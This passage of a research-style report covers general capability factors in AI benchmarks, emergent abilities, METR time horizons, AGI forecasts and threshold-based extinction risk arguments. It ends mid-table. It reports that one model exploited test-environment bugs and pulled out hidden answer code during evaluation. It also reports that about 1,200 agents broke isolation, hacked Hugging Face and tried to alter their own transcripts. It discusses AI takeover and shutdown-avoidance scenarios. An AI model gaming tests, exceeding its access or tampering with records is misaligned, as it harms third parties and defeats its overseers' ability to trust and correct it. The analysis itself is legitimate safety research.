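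Later analyses used other models and tests. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviewed that work and analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered ten widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed major releases from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed its own collection of results in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

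| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, with two further factors at 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation the tests share |
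| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and in most of these analyses one factor dominates. How much of the variation in scores it explains depends heavily on the choice of tests. Krakauer's five tests all use written questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics or code. Epoch AI's collection also includes video, computer use and a factory-building game, and the share falls to about half. Part of that drop may have occurred because Epoch AI estimated missing scores.

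### Turning many benchmarks into one index

If one factor captures most of the differences between models, a single score is a reasonable summary. This is the idea behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, with seven more added in July. Few models have been run on every benchmark, so Epoch AI uses results from models run on several to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has no maximum.

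Epoch AI's data support the index fairly well. Model rankings on two benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.68 when the benchmarks belong to different categories, such as mathematics and programming, and 0.79 when they belong to the same category. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates raises these correlations. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on nearly any test.

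The gaps between scores on the index are harder to interpret than the ranking. *General capability*, a forum post on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. The index may also give a highly specialised model a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

### What remains after the largest factor

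If a single ability explained everything, subtracting the general factor from the scores should leave only noise. Krakauer subtracted it from the scores of the 19 models and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this pattern as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the negative average is mostly an effect of the arithmetic. When all tests have nearly equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model that does better than expected on one test must do worse than expected on others. With five tests whose leftover scores vary equally, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

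Scores were still correlated between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53). This suggests a modest difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened after September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Its share was 92 percent among models from the year to March 2024 and 64 percent among the latest group, but that group contained only four models, too few to establish a decline.

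Epoch AI found a second component that was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. It probably reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agents that write code. A model can have both kinds of skill, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra leads in computer use and also scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark.

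### Why a general factor need not be a single ability

The analyses so far describe differences between models and do not identify a mechanism inside any one of them. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and stereos than cheap ones, so a statistical analysis of cars would show a general factor of quality. No single part of the car produces that factor, which arises because the manufacturer spent more on everything. AI developers likewise use more computing power and data for each new model, which raises its scores on all kinds of tests.

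Two of the analyses try to remove this effect. Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time, which reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), which reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The general factor therefore isn't just due to newer or bigger models being better. Kearns's adjusted correlation is still about as strong as the average correlation between human tests. But neither adjustment fully accounts for the amount and quality of training data, so what remains could still come from some developers doing everything better than others.

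Kearns goes further and calls the general factor in earlier studies illusory, a stand-in for model size. Kearns's preferred analysis in the thesis includes size and converts the scores to a different scale. The dominant factor then splits into three, which explain 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. But converting the scores and leaving size out gives almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the split seems to come from the new scale and does not show that size produced the general factor.

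Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Charles Spearman, who discovered the human general factor in 1904, explained it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that it could arise without any general ability. If the mind has thousands of small, independent parts and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half of the parts each one uses, so the correlation between them will be about 0.5. That is close to the real figure for people, and by the formula above, the first component of twelve such tests would have a share of 54 percent. Others have proposed that separate abilities help one another grow during childhood, which would also make them correlate.

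Defenders of a real general ability point out that the factor predicts education, health and performance at work. They also point to research, cited by Krakauer, in which the factors from independently designed test batteries correlated above 0.95 with each other. This makes the general factor in humans a robust measurement, but Thomson's account predicts much the same agreement for any batteries that sample the mind widely. Oldenburg and colleagues see this dispute as parallel to the one between intelligence realists and pluralists, since both sides accept the correlations but disagree about what produces them.

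Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many tasks together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

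The reason AI skills improve together matters for safety. If it is entirely that they depend on the same underlying ability, a developer could not make a model much better at biology in general without also making it better at designing pathogens. If it is that developers choose to invest in all of them, a developer could choose not to train the dangerous skill, though somebody else could still add it. Correlations between finished models can't distinguish these explanations, but experiments could help, for example by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how much it improves at unrelated ones.

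### An AGI score out of 100

Factor analysis ranks models against one another, so measuring how far they are from people requires a different method. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. A standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

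| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

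GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it ranks higher under any choice of weights. But its distance from AGI depends on how the domain scores are combined. Leaving out sight, hearing and speed would raise its score from 57 to 63 percent, whereas taking the weakest domain as the score would lower it to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They add that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If that comparison is right, the domain scores should not be added up, because strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another.

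The theory groups abilities by how they vary together among people, and machines need not follow the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac tested this by sorting their 12 tests into four of the theory's categories. The resulting statistical model had no interpretable solution, and reading merged with specialised knowledge. Aguilera Briones also points out that the theory does not settle how to adapt human tests to machines or what memory aids a system may use. Both choices can change the result. For example, a model that can hold an entire codebase in its working text can appear to remember things that it will lose when the session ends.

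Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026, which Burnell and Kelly announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* along with a public competition to build the tests. Ryan Burnell had also led the 2023 study that found three factors. According to the news digest Endigest, the framework has ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and it compares each system with the range of results in a representative sample of people. That would settle which humans count as the standard. But the list differs from the one that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which lists mathematics and general knowledge separately and covers social skills within other domains. Both teams drew on human psychology but chose different sets of ten abilities, so using humans as the template still requires a good deal of judgment.

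Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat a score of 100 as the point where danger starts. They list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or carry out AI research without human help.

### Jaggedness and the ARC-AGI-3 results

GPT-5's profile is clearly jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. This is compatible with a strong general factor, because jaggedness describes how a model compares with people, while the factor describes how models compare with one another. An ability that every model lacks does not vary between them, so it contributes nothing to the factor.

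Such gaps can close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The test's designers tried the games on about 500 members of the public and kept only those that people could solve. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading AI system scored below 1 percent when the test launched. The best of them reached 0.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to the maximum in one of its two set-ups, using fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels.

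ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the standard set-up gave only 62.7 percent. In that version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's version also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. When Astra put little effort into reasoning, the gap was wider, with 17.5 percent in the standard version and 98 percent in OpenAI's. The games were the same, so any score of this kind measures a model together with its set-up, and one model can look mediocre or superhuman depending on how the software around it handles memory.

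According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to see an AI system's failures as engineering problems, while pluralists tend to see them as signs of a basic mismatch. On ARC-AGI-3, the realists' expectation was the better one, because the gap has closed. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they leave out the complexity of the real world. Gignac and Szodorai give another reason for caution in *Defining Intelligence* (2024), arguing that current ways of training and testing AI can be expected to produce "artificial achievement", meaning expertise in the kinds of task that developers prepare for, rather than intelligence.

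Long projects have been harder for AI than short puzzles. In the MirrorCode benchmark, models work alone for up to several weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score was 56 percent in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Astra was released two months later, so the score is evidence of unevenness in earlier models, not in Astra.

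### Abilities without a test

Every result above depends on which tests exist, and people tend to build tests that a computer can mark. Kearns's 19 puzzles were all multiple choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues' examples are all in English. Tests also stop being useful for factor analysis once the leading models get nearly everything right, because the scores no longer differ. Researchers then replace them with harder tests, often chosen because current models fail them, so the general factor is based on different tests from one year to the next.

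Epoch AI suggests checking whether the factor also predicts performance on an unusual task that developers have not prepared for. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for it. Some abilities that matter for safety are also slow and difficult to test, such as keeping up a deception for months or coordinating with other copies of the same model. Two models with equal scores on every existing benchmark could differ greatly in these abilities.

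## Whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps

People arguing about whether AI progress is smooth or sudden often mix up three things. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Task performance measures how well the model does on particular tasks, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Effects in the world include jobs changed, money earned and computers broken into. Any of these can change steadily while another jumps.

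Training loss is usually the smoothest measure of a model's progress. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that each tenfold increase in efficiently used computing power lowered the loss by about 11 percent. In 2022, however, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found a bump in the loss curve early in training, when models formed the circuits that let them continue a repeated pattern.

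AI's effects can jump without a comparable jump in performance. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from a series that developers could already use, but public use of chatbots took off only after the company released ChatGPT with a simple chat window in November 2022. Effects can also lag far behind performance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that diffusion trails innovation by decades in safety-critical fields.

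### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

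In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the reported cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. Under such a score, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right gets no credit. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved steadily with model size. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

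Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model completes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps | Task length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | 14 steps |
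| 0.99 | 90% | 60% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps |

On the 50-step task, a model that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 reliability per step still fails more than nine times in ten, but at 0.99 it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Testing only whole tasks would therefore show a useless system suddenly becoming useful, even though tests of single steps would show steady improvement. The jump also disappears on a plot of the natural logarithm of the success rate, which rises from −5.3 to −2.6 to −0.5.

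Users, though, do experience a jump. A business that pays for every attempt needs about 194 tries per success at a reliability of 0.90, 13 at 0.95 and fewer than two at 0.99, so it may well ignore the first two systems and give the work to the third. People who can retry cheaply and recognise a success find systems useful much earlier. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, 200 attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success, which may be enough for someone looking for a flaw in a program but is no use to a surgeon.

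Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. An agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them, and an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step.

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look like emergence. Later work confirmed that scoring explains many, but not all, of the jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on several tests models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain value, even when the score gave partial credit. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues had suggested how such jumps could fit with a smooth loss curve. If a model learns thousands of separate skills, each one suddenly, and common skills come before rare ones, the small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

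Safety planning depends more on whether developers can predict an ability than on whether its curve is smooth. Ruan and colleagues analyzed 77 base models and found a strong general factor. They also showed that several supposedly emergent abilities follow an S-shaped curve that developers can estimate from weaker models. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss, because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. A developer can therefore predict a new model's loss and still be surprised by what the model can do.

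### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons avoid some problems with all-or-nothing scores because they measure how long a task a model can complete, instead of the percentage of a fixed set of tasks it completes. In the last column of the table, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the model complete a task about ten times longer. If errors fall by a constant percentage each month, this length grows exponentially and shows no sudden take-off on a logarithmic plot.

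Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They work at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50 percent. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed at 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks, and would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish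 a task much faster than people do.

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points fall near a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. The original estimate was about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

Progress has since sped up, but without a sudden jump. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress that year turned out to be somewhat faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, but several much larger training runs produced no very large jump. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 131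 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the horizon's doubling time, about 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows 10-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months. Progress has become much faster, although the horizon never jumped suddenly.

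### How far to trust the numbers

The horizons of the newest models are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. In its January update, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

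The choice of tasks also changes the results. With the January tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Because horizons rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the estimated trend since 2023 became steeper for the same models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones.

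Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

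The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same number, which moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. The slope could still change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

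Even a perfectly measured trend would not show that ability grows smoothly. *General capability* questions whether equal steps on Epoch AI's index represent equal gains in ability, and the same doubt applies to hours. Going from one minute to two may not be as large a gain as going from 20 hours to 40. The straight line on METR's plot also becomes a steep upward curve on a linear scale, so "smooth" and "explosive" can describe the same data.

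### Forecasting without a definition of AGI

A continuous measure lets people make and check forecasts without agreeing on what AGI is. They need only choose a task length and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A full-time working month is about 160 hours, which is 5.9 times 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach month-long software tasks in about 9 months, around August 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would take about 18 months, until around May 2028.

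If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than estimated, the faster forecast would slip by only a little over four months. A user who needs 80 percent success instead of 50 would face a longer delay. For the invented model above, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent one, and closing that gap would take 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the faster pace.

Cotra, who works at METR, made such a forecast in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this guess was much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is nevertheless close to the January median, though the new tasks are harder and the two figures aren't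 strictly comparable.

Such forecasts assume a constant doubling time, but it could shrink if AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

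Intelligence realists and pluralists can both accept the calculation. They are more likely to disagree about whether a model that can do a month's worth of programming work can also do a month's worth of management, scientific research or persuasion.

### Tasks that are hard to score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They tried to measure the latter by having leading AI agents carry out research and write papers. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected all the papers.

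Training methods may explain the gap. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If this is the main cause, the gap will last until developers find another way to train judgment, or until skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

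METR's own results are consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

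The dispute over emergent abilities helps reconcile these findings. "Useful" and "accepted for publication" are all-or-nothing scores, so they can stay at zero for years while the work improves. METR's rating, which gives partial credit, shows improvement. The rejected papers are therefore good evidence of a gap, but weak evidence that it is growing or will close slowly.

Results from ordinary office work are further evidence of a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. All six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index, fell short of the standard it expects of an employee.

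Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the benchmark horizons were converted from Epoch AI's index, not measured directly by METR.

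A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Slower growth would make the delay far longer, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. This is more direct evidence of a widening gap than the rejected papers are, but it covers one company over four months.

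A horizon does not measure how much a model helps its user, so researchers have to measure that separately. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, with an easily checked result, so the benefit may differ in messier work.

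### From the shape of a curve to a threshold

Capability can grow smoothly and still have abrupt consequences. If a river rises ten centimetres an hour beside a town with a two-metre embankment, the town stays dry for twenty hours and then floods. Predicting the flood requires knowing the height of the embankment as well as the record of water levels. METR's plot does not include the equivalent information for AI, such as how many steps an attack requires, how often defenders catch a failed attempt, or how much of a job a person must still check.

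A better argument for the continuous view than the smoothness of the loss curve is that different uses become practical at different levels of reliability. If a thousand occupations each change abruptly but at different times, the economy as a whole changes gradually, just as many small jumps in skill can add up to a smooth loss curve. The argument fails if many of the jumps come at once, for example because one new model makes the same kind of attack possible against many targets. It also fails if a single ability matters far more than the others.

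A jump in one score is also poor evidence of a threshold. The steep rise on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came partly from the software around the model, and the test consists only of games. Even a jump in useful ability can fall short of the level that would change the risk. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found "a substantial step" up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

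## Risk models that depend on a threshold and the measures they favour

The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction is that, beyond a level of capability no system has yet reached, an AI with the wrong goals could overpower people, and nobody could undo the mistake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) made this case in *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put it more starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

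### The four premises

Bostrom argues that machines that surpass human brains in general intelligence could control the fate of humans, much as humans now have more control over the fate of gorillas than gorillas do. Humans have the advantage of building the machines, but Bostrom expects that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

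The argument has four premises, which make different assumptions about general intelligence:

| Premise | Must intelligence be one property? | Must there be a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes people at the abilities that matter for control, such as science, strategy and persuasion | No, but it would help | No |
| The AI's goals conflict with human interests | No | No |
| The AI can act on its goals despite human resistance | No | Yes, relative to human defences |
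| Afterwards, people cannot correct the mistake | No | Yes |

Realists can defend the premise about competence more easily, since a single capacity would probably raise all these abilities together. Pluralists could still accept it, because one system, or several working together, might acquire the abilities one by one.

Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards realism. In MIRI's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that humans have built machines that fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although evolution prepared people for neither. They illustrate generality with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies the map and can then find her way anywhere. They focus on how much a system can learn, which is close to Chollet's view. But they acknowledge that no mature theory of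 generality exists, and they write that generality "admits of degrees". So they don't place the threshold at the moment when general intelligence arrives.

The premise about goals needs no threshold, because a weak system can have bad goals too. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers can't choose an AI system's goals precisely, because they train it instead of designing it line by line. Lawfare's review of their book considers three questions open: how difficult alignment is (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company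 works on automating jobs, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

Critics of the premise about acting on goals often distinguish capability from power. Narayanan and Kapoor use this distinction to argue that people can limit what AI systems are in a position to do. Proponents of threshold models reply that a capable enough system would get the access it lacks by exploiting software flaws or persuading people.

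An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents had used their abilities to gain access that nobody had given them. But people discovered and investigated the break-in, so this mistake was still correctable.

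### Whether gradual progress removes the problem

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Critics of the threshold argument expect the same to work for AI. A commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says the usual response to Yudkowsky is that people can experiment and learn from earlier failures.

Defenders reply that lessons from intermediate systems may not carry over. However many of these systems developers test, they do all the testing while failure is survivable, and the results have to hold once it isn't. One defender wrote in a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them". A critic in the same discussion agreed that the two situations differ but thought they might be similar in the respects that matter, just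 as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

There is at least one reason to expect stronger systems to behave differently from weaker ones. A system with bad goals has a reason to behave well only while it would lose a conflict with people. Good behaviour in weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about their goals. Gradual progress helps more if researchers learn to examine goals directly, or if weaker systems misbehave too early and get caught, as the OpenAI agents did.

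This premise doesn't require a sharp capability threshold. The chance that a takeover would succeed could rise slowly over several generations of models, and a successful takeover would still be permanent. But the speed of that increase affects how much people can learn as it happens. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem*, a short statement of the extinction argument, guessed that a three-year period of near-human AGI before superintelligence would make an AI takeover look three times less likely. Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky later criticised in detail, that a slow take-off also means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner.

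In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break podcast guests' arguments about AI into premises. They found that Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about such things as how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Across the debate about extinction, opposing guests differed mainly over forecasts and causes, while definitions and values mattered more in the debate about relationships with AI. This counts against the idea that the meaning of "AGI" drives the dispute over extinction, although guests left about 40 percent of their definitional premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

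### How smooth growth could produce a threshold

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason to expect a threshold. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine, which could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day, so OpenAI could match the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

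An AI workforce would matter less if some of the work still required people. Suppose AI does its share of a project instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed, one task after another. If AI does 90 percent of the work, the project goes 10 times faster. At 99 percent it goes 100 times faster, and at 100 percent people no longer limit the speed. Steady growth in the automated share can therefore cause a steep rise in speed near the end. Anthropic says AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

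Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists summarise this with a number r, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, produces r doublings of the efficiency of AI software. If the amount of hardware is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that it can run. Each further doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it. If there is no parallelisation penalty, so that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

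2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 111 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 15 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. The change at r = 1 is gradual, since values of 0.99 and 1.01 would give nearly the same results for years. The level of capability that matters in this model is the one at which AI can take over the research; r = 1 is not a level of intelligence.

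### Estimates of r and the objections to them

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past gains in efficiency. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from data on computer vision and adjust them for other factors. Ho and Whitfill (2025) cover several fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) relies mainly on the fall in computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and compares the result with other estimates, including one by Erdil and colleagues from computer chess.

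| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
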